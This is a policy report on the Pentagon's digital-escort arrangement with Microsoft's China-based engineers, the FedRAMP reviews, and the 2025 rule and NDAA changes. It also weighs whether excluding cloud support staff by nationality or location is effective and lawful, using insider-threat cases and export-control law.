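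By October 2023 FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions. Its interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and so did the Justice Department, which was already using GCC High. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which examined only two of the product's many services. The team found weaknesses in how Microsoft looked for and repaired vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a covering report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

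The reviewers said they approved GCC High because so many agencies were already using it that a refusal would have disrupted their work. Agencies could use the product while FedRAMP was still considering it. This gave Microsoft little reason to hurry, because the longer the review took, the more disruptive a refusal would be.

Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had never received the team's critical findings. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for the diagrams. His complaint about the lack of a standard is partly fair, but FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

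The dispute over GCC High was about encryption, so it does not show what FedRAMP would have done if it had learned about engineers in China. The use of those engineers would have been much easier to explain to a minister or a newspaper than a missing diagram. But DISA would also have been reviewing a cloud that the military already relied on, and might have imposed conditions rather than refused approval.

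### The assessor's independence

Microsoft hired a company called Kratos to guide it through its first FedRAMP and Defense Department authorisations and then carry out the annual assessments. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos told ProPublica, "The government approved what we paid Kratos to tell the government to approve." A former official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, compared the system to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector.

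Kratos "vehemently denies" that its assessments are for sale, and points out that an independent non-profit body accredits and audits it. Microsoft said it was following FedRAMP's process, which requires a certified assessor. The GSA says auditors who meet professional standards have no inherent conflict of interest.

But FedRAMP's own conduct suggests that it saw a problem. It encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients or include in official reports. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos both did this in 2020, saying that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly. Kratos disputes this, saying that Microsoft submitted every required diagram and that Kratos would never approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP later placed Kratos on a corrective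 action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

Assessors may also sell advice. Kratos advertises both formal audits and help with preparing for FedRAMP, and its data sheet *FedRAMP* describes its teams as "cross trained" in both. A firm's future income can therefore depend on clients who want to pass, though none of this shows that the same people advised Microsoft and then audited it.

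How much the conflict of interest affected the approval of escorts depends on what Kratos knew. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when asked whether its assessors realised that unscreened personnel could include foreign workers. Their failure to raise the issue would be hard to excuse if they did, but otherwise an assessor paid by the government could have made the same mistake. Kratos describes its job as determining whether controls "are documented accurately", and Microsoft's sentence about escorts was accurate. DISA also accepted the plan, although it took no fee from Microsoft.

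### What a paper review can reveal about staff

A reviewer can learn from a security plan which jobs require a background investigation, who may grant exceptions and whether the policy conflicts with the rules. FDD wants plans to also give the location, nationality and employer of everyone with access, including subcontractors' workers. If DISA had required this in 2025, Microsoft would have had to mention China or make a false statement. A false statement carries more risk than a vague one, since the GSA says it refers credible evidence of material falsehoods to investigators.

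Reviewers are better at noticing missing information than misleading wording. FedRAMP's *RFC-0003 Review Initiation Checks (RICs)* offers providers checklists of the points they most often misunderstand or leave incomplete, which commonly cause rework after the first review. Such a check would help with a missing diagram but would do little about the phrase "non-screened personnel", which counts as a complete answer unless someone has asked for a country.

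Even a candid plan describes only how a provider intends to work. The provider can state that every escort has a clearance and has completed a course, and a reviewer can ask for the certificates. But the reviewer cannot learn from the plan whether an escort understood a particular command, or how many of last month's sessions involved engineers in China.

A plan also goes out of date. DISA requires 30 days' notice of significant changes, but for services in FedRAMP's catalogue, only changes to the scope of the authorisation or the boundary of the system it covers count as significant. A provider could move a support team from Dublin to Shanghai without obviously changing either.

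A live demonstration, like the one Microsoft gave Kratos, shows more about how the arrangement works, but the provider picks the engineer, the escort and the task. To learn who normally does the work, a reviewer would need to choose which real sessions to examine and get records of them that include each engineer's location and employer.

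## What did the Pentagon and Congress change afterwards?

The Defense Department and Congress barred engineers in China from the department's cloud but kept digital escorts. Under the department's September 2025 rules, an engineer in a friendly country can still send commands through an escort, as long as the escort understands the system and the provider logs what happens. In December, Congress wrote the ban on China into law and included Russia, Iran and North Korea. Published accounts differ on whether the law excludes people by citizenship or by location, which determines whether it bars a Chinese citizen working in the United States or an American working in China.

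### July and August 2025

Microsoft gave way within days of the first article, which appeared on 15 July. On 18 July, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, asked Hegseth which defence contractors used Chinese personnel to maintain the department's systems. Hegseth promised to look into it and wrote on X that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". ProPublica reported that a few hours later Microsoft's chief communications officer, Frank Shaw, announced that "no China-based engineering teams" were providing technical assistance for the department's cloud.

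Hegseth's commitment was much broader than Shaw's because it ruled out every foreign engineer, which would have removed the main reason for having escorts. Shaw had ruled out only teams based in China, so his promise did not cover a Chinese citizen working for Microsoft in Canada.

Hegseth also signed a memo ordering a two-week review of the department's cloud services. According to Edwards (2025) in the trade publication Executive Gov, the review was meant to ensure that no foreign involvement in those services could compromise military systems. This is probably the review that his office described in August as complete.

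By then the department had backed away from the "never" in Hegseth's post. It told ProPublica that it might accept escorted, view-only support from engineers in some countries. This was easier to carry out than a complete ban, because Microsoft's foreign engineers had maintained these systems for years. If they had all stopped at once, there might have been nobody to repair some faults.

About a week later, Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" over a "breach of trust". He announced the investigation and the outside audit of the escort programme at the same time. The letter was a mild penalty compared with a cure notice, which can lead the government to terminate a contract if the company does not fix the problem. The department did not publish the letter or give ProPublica a copy.

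Hegseth said the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk, which suggests why he went no further. The department could change the rules, but it would have struggled to threaten Microsoft with termination over an arrangement that DISA had authorised.

### The September guide

The Pentagon revised the Security Requirements Guide, DISA's rules for cloud providers. The new text, as ProPublica quoted it, limits who may work on the department's cloud, sets a standard for escorts and specifies what providers must record.

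Only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may now work on these systems. ProPublica described this as a ban on China-based personnel, but "from" can refer to citizenship, residence or birth. An engineer who was born in Chengdu but is now a Canadian citizen living in Toronto is from Canada by citizenship and residence, but from China by birth. The guide also requires providers to log the "country of origin" of the people involved, which suggests that its drafters cared about more than where someone works. A cautious provider will exclude anyone with a Chinese passport or address, but it has little guidance on birthplace.

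Escorts must now be "technically qualified" in the code, system or technology they give an engineer access to. This addresses the main weakness of the old arrangement. DISA had previously been reluctant to set such standards for commercial providers.

Complying fully with the requirement would be expensive. Someone who understands firewalls may not understand storage faults, so a provider would need escorts with many specialisms and a way to match each request to the right one. Few such people would accept the hourly pay that Insight Global advertised. If Erickson, the former Microsoft engineer, was right that only a service's own staff can fix its deeper faults, an escort fully qualified to check a repair could often carry it out alone, and the provider would have much less reason to call an engineer abroad.

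This clause could therefore reduce escorting more than the ban on adversarial countries does, but only if somebody enforces it. A provider could declare its escorts qualified after a short course, as Microsoft did when it cited their "specific training" in July. The passages ProPublica quoted don't mention an examination, a certificate or an outside judge.

The third change is to the audit logs, which "must include identification of the escort and escorted". They must also record the commands the escort executed and the settings that changed. An auditor with these logs could count sessions by country, which a reviewer of Microsoft's February 2025 security plan could not do. Investigators could trace a harmful command to the engineer who wrote it as well as to the escort who entered it.

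Whether they would notice the command depends on how much the provider records. If an escort runs Erickson's example, "fix_servers.sh", a log containing only that line would show the script's name and the people involved, but not the commands inside the script. The provider would have to save the whole script and anything it downloaded, and someone with the right knowledge would have to read them. The department also needs a right to inspect the log, because the provider keeps it.

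Together, the new rules give a provider better authority to use a well-qualified escort for an engineer in, say, Poland than it had before the scandal. Microsoft no longer needs to rely on its narrow reading of "access" to justify escorting, because the September text is plainly written on the assumption that foreign engineers will keep working under supervision.

### Stefanik's draft

Congress meanwhile had a convenient way to respond through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its version on 15 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. That was the day the first article appeared, so any response had to come later.

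In September, Elise Stefanik (2025), a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, proposed barring citizens of any "foreign country of concern" from maintaining, administering, operating, using or accessing any Defense Department cloud system. Under her *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, the ban would apply "regardless of whether the individual is supervised by a citizen" of the United States, so it would cover engineers working with an escort.

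The amendment also addressed Microsoft's argument about direct access. Stefanik defined direct access to include reaching a system "through proxy, virtual, administrative, or programmatic means" in a way that allows someone to change or control it. "Proxy" may have its technical meaning here, a computer that relays traffic, but the word also fits an escort. She defined indirect access as obtaining information about a system's technical details, operation or security, such as configurations, network architecture, performance metrics and access logs.

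Under these definitions, a Chinese citizen working as an engineer in Shanghai gains indirect access by reading a system's logs to find a fault, and probably gains direct access when an escort runs the engineer's command to fix it. The definitions would also have stopped Chinese citizens from giving the view-only support that the department had discussed in August, because a person has to view something to diagnose a fault.

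The draft was too broad in places. It barred citizens of these countries from "using" a defence cloud, with no exception for members of the armed forces. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence can enlist in the US Army, but under the draft could not have used Army email that ran on a department cloud. The draft also barred citizens of these countries from acting to "receive information about" the department's cloud systems, which, read literally, might cover a sales brochure.

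Its title was broader still, referring to people "who are not citizens of the United States or allied countries", whereas the ban itself covered only citizens of countries of concern. Indian citizens fit the title's description but were not covered by the ban, because India is neither a treaty ally of the United States nor a country of concern. The operative wording would normally prevail over the title. But Stefanik's measure also required the defense secretary to write regulations allowing only people he considered "appropriate" to work on the systems, which he could have used to exclude Indians, or all foreigners.

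The draft would have required the department to examine every cloud contract then in force for breaches of an existing clause on disclosing staff who work in China. The department would also have had to identify the contracts under which unauthorised people had gained access to any government cloud, with or without supervision, count how many of those people were citizens of countries of concern, and report to the armed services committees. That count would have been valuable because the public figures for Microsoft's escort sessions come from a few people who worked on them.

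### What Congress enacted

President Trump signed the act, which contains the ban in section 1692, on 18 December 2025. According to ProPublica, the defense secretary must prevent people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from having "direct or indirect" access to the department's cloud. The word "indirect" matters most for escorting. Microsoft could say that an engineer who dictates commands has no direct access, but it would be hard to argue that the engineer has no indirect access.

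Accounts conflict on whom the section covers. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of foreign countries of concern. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations". ProPublica's article uses both "based in" and "from", so it is consistent with either account.

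The test in the final bill seems more likely to be location than citizenship. GovWin IQ's account follows Stefanik's draft almost phrase by phrase, including the reference to supervision by a US citizen, so it may have taken the citizenship test from her draft too. Nothing in her draft matches Nextgov's phrase about physical location, so its reporter probably took it from the final bill. The title also changed, and the one GovWin IQ gives for section 1692 refers to access by "certain individuals" without mentioning citizens.

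The reaction of BSA, a trade group for the enterprise software industry, also suggests that Congress rewrote the draft. In *Progress in NDAA on IT Modernization and Government AI Adoption* (2025), BSA welcomed "clearer statutory definitions" and a narrower focus on "core security concerns". BSA had an interest in a lighter rule, so its praise is a fair sign that the industry got some of what it wanted. It does not establish which test Congress chose. The section might use both tests, which would make each summary partly right. Only the wording of the statute can settle this, so a provider would be unwise to rely on a summary.

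### Three engineers

The examples below show the difference by applying the rules to particular engineers. Each engineer works for a cloud provider and wants to help repair a Defense Department system through an escort.

| Engineer | Stefanik's draft | Section 1692, if location is the test | September 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Seattle | Barred | Not barred | Probably barred |
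| US citizen in Shanghai | Not barred | Barred | Probably barred |
| Indian citizen in Hyderabad | Not barred | Not barred | Allowed with a qualified escort |

If section 1692 is based on citizenship instead, it produces the same results as the draft. If it uses both tests, it bars the engineers in Seattle and Shanghai but not the one in Hyderabad.

The outcome in the Seattle case also depends on the engineer's immigration status. An engineer with permanent residence counts as a US person and, under a location test, could pass the required background investigation and hold an administrator's account at Impact Levels 4 and 5 without an escort. The September guide may rule that out, depending on what "from" an adversarial country means. A colleague with the same passport but only a temporary work visa is a foreign person, who could not have an account and would need an escort. The guide probably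 forbids escorted access for someone from an adversarial country.

Stefanik's ban was based on citizenship, so it would not have applied to an American engineer in Shanghai, who lives under Chinese law and could come under pressure from the Chinese security services. The draft also made no exception for US citizens who hold a second citizenship in a country of concern, such as an American in Ohio who is also an Iranian citizen.

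Under a location test, an engineer's eligibility can change when they travel or relocate. An engineer from the Shanghai office could become eligible by transferring to Singapore, while one from Hyderabad would become ineligible during a business trip to Beijing. A provider would therefore have to check where its staff were at the time of each session. This difficulty is separate from whether either kind of exclusion reduces the risk and whether employers can lawfully apply it.

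None of these rules excludes the Indian citizen in Hyderabad, although Hegseth's July statement would have kept such engineers out. The engineer still cannot hold an account on the system, but can diagnose the fault and dictate the repair to the escort. The practical change for this engineer since July 2025 is that the escort is supposed to understand the commands.

A provider's obligations also depend on whether the test is citizenship or location. GovWin IQ advised contractors to verify the citizenship of everyone who works on defence clouds and to expect audits of their subcontractors. If location is the test, a citizenship check would unnecessarily flag the foreign engineer in Seattle and miss the US citizen in Shanghai. Until the question is settled, it is safest for providers to record the citizenship and location of every worker, including those who work for staffing companies.

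### Putting the law into effect

A statute of this kind usually needs regulations to implement it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, warns that some of the act's provisions will not take effect until officials amend the procurement regulations, which can take two to four years or longer. The firm lists section 1692 among several restrictions on dealings with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but does not say whether that section must wait for the amendments.

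A delay would matter less here than elsewhere, because the September guide already excludes personnel from adversarial countries. The statute mainly adds permanence, since only Congress can repeal section 1692. The department wrote the guide and could relax it, as DISA had relaxed other requirements over the years.

Congress also required the secretary to brief the defence committees by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years, ProPublica reported. The yearly briefings must cover the "effectiveness of controls, security incidents, and recommendations" for further action. If the department answers fully, the committees will learn whether anyone has misused an escorted session, though such briefings often stay private.

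It is less certain that the law kept the contract review from Stefanik's draft. GovWin IQ lists the review as part of section 1692, but its summary does not reliably show what changed between the draft and the law. The inspector general's audit, which began in March 2026, may partly serve the same purpose. But it covers contractors "in" countries of concern, so it may not count Chinese citizens who work elsewhere.

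Other parts of the act could strengthen or weaken these controls. Section 1623 puts the department's insider threat programme into permanent law, and the act's explanatory statement calls for a plan to monitor more user activity on unclassified networks, according to Greenberg Traurig. Microsoft's escorts worked on unclassified systems, so the extra monitoring could help if it extends to providers' clouds. Section 1513, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, requires a security framework for the department's AI systems, including their model weights.

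But Congress also wanted the department to buy commercial technology faster. BSA praised section 1521 for moving towards security approvals that take "weeks or months rather than years". Some of the old delay was pointless, but reviewers will have less time to ask who "non-screened personnel" are. In contracts for commercial products and services, section 1824 limits flow-down clauses, which require a company to bind its subcontractors to the same duties. Many cloud services are commercial services and many of Microsoft's escorts worked for subcontractors, so the department should make sure it can still apply its new escort requirements to subcontractors.

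Congress can clear up the confusion in the next annual act. The armed services committees reported the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 15 June 2026, two weeks after the first briefing was due. Greenberg Traurig had expected fewer procurement changes than in the previous year, but thought Congress might tidy up its many overlapping restrictions on the four adversary countries. A single definition of who is "from" one of those countries would be a good start.

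### Civilian agencies

The September guide and section 1692 cover the Defense Department's cloud, but not the civilian departments whose systems Microsoft had also maintained with staff in China. The Justice Department has its own, stricter citizenship rule, but it was already in force while the Chinese engineers were working.

The main change for these departments in 2025 was voluntary. Microsoft suggested that it would stop using engineers in China for them too, according to ProPublica, but its statement was vaguer than Shaw's about the Defense Department. Hegseth said that his department was working with the rest of the government "to ensure that all U.S. networks are protected", but he had no authority over civilian agencies' contracts. An agency that wants the September guide's standards for escorts and logs would have to write them into its own agreement with the provider.

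## Does excluding staff by nationality or location reduce the risk, and is it lawful?

Excluding staff who work in China reduces a real risk, because the Chinese state can order people within its reach to help its intelligence services. The case for excluding Chinese citizens who live elsewhere is weaker, and US employment law often forbids excluding them unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Neither rule does much to prevent harm from bribery, grudges or false identities, which led to several well-documented recent cases.

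### What Chinese law can compel

Under Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies", according to the text a Canadian member of parliament read out in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca. Article 14 lets the agencies call on people for that help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* translates the verb there as "request", while a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site, uses "require". Either way, Article 7 already makes cooperation a duty. Under Article 16, officials may also enter restricted premises, question people and collect files.

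The law limits these powers to intelligence work done "in accordance with law", but the limit is loose. Lawfare explains that the law's concept of national security covers almost any economic or technological issue, at home or abroad, so a foreign company's AI model could easily qualify. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar of Chinese law, told ProPublica that officials may collect data "as long as they're doing something that they've deemed legitimate". An engineer who thought a demand was unlawful would have little chance of successfully challenging it.

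Daum said the security services could use a foreign company's support team by placing an intelligence officer in one of the jobs or by questioning existing staff for information. They could also obtain data without an engineer's cooperation. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, reads China's cybersecurity law as requiring that data stored in the country be accessible to Chinese intelligence services. Under that reading, if an engineer in Shanghai saves a customer's log files on an office server, the intelligence services could get the files from the server.

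There is no public count of how often Chinese agencies use these powers against cloud engineers. Other states can also compel companies. US courts can order American providers to hand over data they hold abroad, which is one reason some European customers want European operators. The risk to a customer depends on whether the state that can give the orders also wants the customer's secrets.

### Location and citizenship

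A government's power to compel an engineer depends mainly on where the engineer is. Police in Shanghai can detain an engineer who lives there, whatever passport they hold, and search their home and office. Vetting is also harder, since an American investigator cannot freely interview neighbours in China or rely on local records. The United States has no extradition treaty with China under which to request the return of an engineer who steals something. A rule that excludes people working in China deals with all of these problems.

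The argument for excluding staff by citizenship, rather than location, depends on indirect pressure. The Canadian MP said that the intelligence law binds Chinese nationals "at home and abroad", and the text of Article 7 does not exempt citizens who emigrate. But China cannot send officers to arrest an engineer in Seattle, so it has to use means such as threatening the engineer's parents in Chengdu, taking property there or refusing to renew a passport.

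Such pressure can be severe, but citizenship is a poor guide to who is exposed to it. An engineer who became an American citizen last year may still have parents in Chengdu, while a Chinese citizen who left as a child may have no close relatives in China. Only the threat over the passport depends on citizenship. A customer worried about family pressure would learn more by asking about relatives, travel and financial ties, though these questions are intrusive and people can lie.

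Exclusion also reduces the number of experts available. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. These figures are for researchers, and the mix among cloud support engineers may be different. Still, a broad exclusion would worsen the shortage of screened experts that led Microsoft to use escorts. Customers might then wait longer for repairs or get them from less competent engineers.

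### The insiders in recent cases

Linwei Ding's case is the strongest support for a citizenship rule. Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a software engineer at Google in California. According to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

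A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the convictions for theft (ChinaTechNews, *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*, 2026). In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding, including his company (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

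A ban on Chinese citizens would have stopped Ding, but a ban on staff in China would not formally have applied to him, although he spent some of this time there. The 2024 indictment alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as though he was there. A location rule therefore depends on the employer's ability to check where staff are. The court's ruling, however, weakens the idea that Ding acted under state compulsion. His known motive was to get rich, which an American engineer with a start-up might share. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft nevertheless went on for 11 months, which is stronger evidence of poor monitoring at Google than of a risk tied to Ding's nationality.

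**Coinbase**, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' details. Many of the agents worked in India for an outsourcing company, TaskUs. The agents had legitimate access to names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but not to passwords or the keys that control customers' funds. The breach affected about 69,000 people. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive said police in Hyderabad had arrested a former agent.

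India is not an adversary under the Pentagon's rules or section 1692, so neither would have kept these agents out. A rule allowing only US-based staff would have, but it would not have ended bribery. In an earlier case, a Pakistani man, Muhammad Fahd, paid AT&T call-centre workers in Washington state to unlock phones, and later to install malicious software on the company's network. AT&T lost more than $200 million, and a US court sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021. Higher wages may make staff more expensive to bribe, but one of those workers received over $400,000. The arrest in Hyderabad shows that an insider abroad can be arrested if the local police are willing to act.

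Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for Opexus, a company that hosts software for federal agencies. Both had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to crimes that included breaking into State Department systems. Opexus later hired them, then fired them in February 2025. According to the indictment, Muneeb Akhter still had access and deleted about 96 databases of government information within an hour of being fired. Prosecutors also alleged that he asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. They charged both brothers in December 2025.

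Rules about China or foreign-based staff were irrelevant to the Akhters. An ordinary search for their names would have turned up their earlier convictions, and Opexus could have cut off their accounts before telling them they had lost their jobs. A customer that asks a provider only about foreigners may overlook insiders like these.

North Korean workers get past nationality rules by posing as other people. Christina Chapman, an American, ran a "laptop farm" in her Arizona home, where she received employers' computers and connected them so that workers overseas appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

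Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a US citizen in Maryland, took part in a simpler fraud that required no forged documents. A contractor interviewed him by video, looked at his US passport and put him on a software project for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong then let a man in China, whom prosecutors believe to be North Korean, do the work through his laptop. A court sentenced Vong to 15 months in prison in December 2025. The contractor had checked Vong's citizenship correctly, but that check did not cover the man doing the work. A provider that wants to exclude people in China has to confirm who is at the keyboard during each session, which usually requires company-controlled devices, strong login checks and occasional live contact.

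### What the spy statistics can and cannot support

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that favours immigration, compiled one of the larger datasets of spies in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). He identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil against the government or businesses between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born in the United States, 583 were born abroad and 12 were of unknown origin.

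Three-fifths of the spies were native-born, so a rule against immigrants would have missed most of them. But immigrants were a much smaller part of the population. Nowrasteh calculated that the yearly chance of being an identified spy was about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born resident and 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born one, which makes the foreign-born rate about six times as high.

That ratio does not apply to cloud engineers. The denominators include children, retired people and everyone else without access to secrets. The native-born share is inflated because many government secrets are open only to citizens, and any extra scrutiny of immigrants would inflate the foreign-born share. The dataset counts only detected spies. It also records birthplace, so naturalised Americans count as foreign-born even though a citizenship rule would admit them. Most importantly for Microsoft's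 arrangement, the dataset covers espionage on American soil, so it leaves out engineers who work abroad.

These figures show that foreign ties sometimes matter and that citizens can also pose a risk. A customer cannot use the figures to work out how much risk it would remove by excluding a particular engineer.

### Export rules and model weights

US export law gives some companies a legal reason to consider nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the central provision, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats it as having sent them to India. The rule does not apply to US persons.

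The company needs a licence only if the rules control that technology for that country. A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Many people had concluded from the announcement that the control had gone. Commerce's export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. This also removed the list entry for weights, 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

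Model weights thus no longer have their own entry, but Commerce can still require a licence by writing to a single company. It did so on 12 June 2026, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States. Anthropic said it included "foreign national Anthropic employees", as quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

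Two weeks later, in a second letter, Lutnick exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, specifically ended the licence requirement for deemed exports.

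The order's legal basis was uncertain. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented". Commerce had relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, yet restricted every foreign person. It also treated sending prompts to a model as receiving an export, which contradicted its own earlier opinions. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), those opinions said that a foreign user of software on a US server did not receive an export unless the user could download the software or otherwise obtained code or controlled technology. An Anthropic customer sued but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls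 in Law360* (2026). That suit therefore produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power it used.

Unlike people who type prompts, some provider staff can reach the model's weights. An earlier article in Just Security points out that anyone who copied the weights could modify the model for malicious purposes as well as run it. Harvard Law Review considers that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, but notes that Commerce does not count "theoretical or potential access" as a release. On that reasoning, a foreign administrator who could read a server's memory but never does so has not received an export, while one who opens the weights file probably has. Even then, the developer would need a licence only if a control applied to those weights at the time.

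Where an export control applies, the difficulty of giving an engineer access depends on their nationality. According to Just Security, licence exceptions allow companies to release some technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, who cannot do the controlled work while it is pending. Military technology falls under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and the policy there is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A provider might reasonably find it easier to assign somebody else, but export law does not give it general permission to stop hiring foreigners.

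### Limits in employment law

The main federal limit is 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which forbids employers with four or more workers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or fire. It protects US citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. An employer may still discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order, or federal, state or local government contract requires it, or if the attorney general approves the restriction as essential for doing business with a government agency.

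A contract with a private customer is not on that list. If a bank tells a cloud provider to use only US citizens, and the provider turns away a qualified permanent resident for that reason, the bank's instruction is not a defence. Pentagon contracts at Impact Level 6 are different because the department's own rules require citizens.

Companies have often misread export rules as requiring them to hire only citizens. In 2019, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay a $44,626 civil penalty after the Justice Department found that it had published at least 25 job advertisements with unlawful citizenship requirements. The company had misunderstood the export regulations, which treat all US persons alike. General Motors paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement over its export compliance checks on workers, which included demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents. These sums were small for such companies,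 but each settlement also required changes to how the company recruited or checked people.

Section 1324b does not protect an engineer on a temporary work visa from citizenship discrimination, so that statute usually allows a provider to insist on US persons. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits larger employers from discriminating by national origin in hiring and in the terms of a job, including who gets which assignments. It exempts positions subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a company cannot create such a requirement itself. Some courts have also allowed visa holders to sue private employers under an older civil rights law, 42 U.S.C. 1981, which protects the right to make contracts. A policy excluding everyone born in China would be much harder to defend than one requiring US persons.

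Closer vetting also raises legal difficulties. California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, requires an employer that commissions certain background reports to tell the worker what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The worker may also ask for a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because the subject of a counterintelligence assessment should not see it. The government could keep the sensitive information and send employers only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum raised the possibility of the government giving AI companies such help.

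### The choices open to a private customer

A private customer has the most freedom when it restricts support staff by location. It can require that support come only from particular countries, and section 1324b does not stop a provider from declining to use a team in Shanghai. Restricting location also addresses the stronger of the two security arguments. A list of permitted countries is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a contract that excluded only China would let the provider move the work to any other country.

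If the customer also wants a nationality rule in the United States, "US persons" is a more defensible standard than "US citizens". It closely matches the groups that section 1324b protects and the people who can receive controlled technology without a licence. It would still admit a Chinese citizen with permanent residence, and a customer that finds this unacceptable cannot simply ask for an extra exclusion. Some contracts already contain nationality terms, but a term can be unlawful even if the provider has agreed to it.

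For the few people who could copy model weights, individual vetting fits the risk better than a blanket exclusion. Even the arms regulations have a provision that, as Just Security describes it, permits certain transfers if the employer screens workers for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing dealings with their agents. Just Security recommends light checks for most AI company staff and the most rigorous for those who can move raw weights or disable safeguards. The same graduated approach would suit a cloud provider, although the customer would normally have to take the provider's word for the results.

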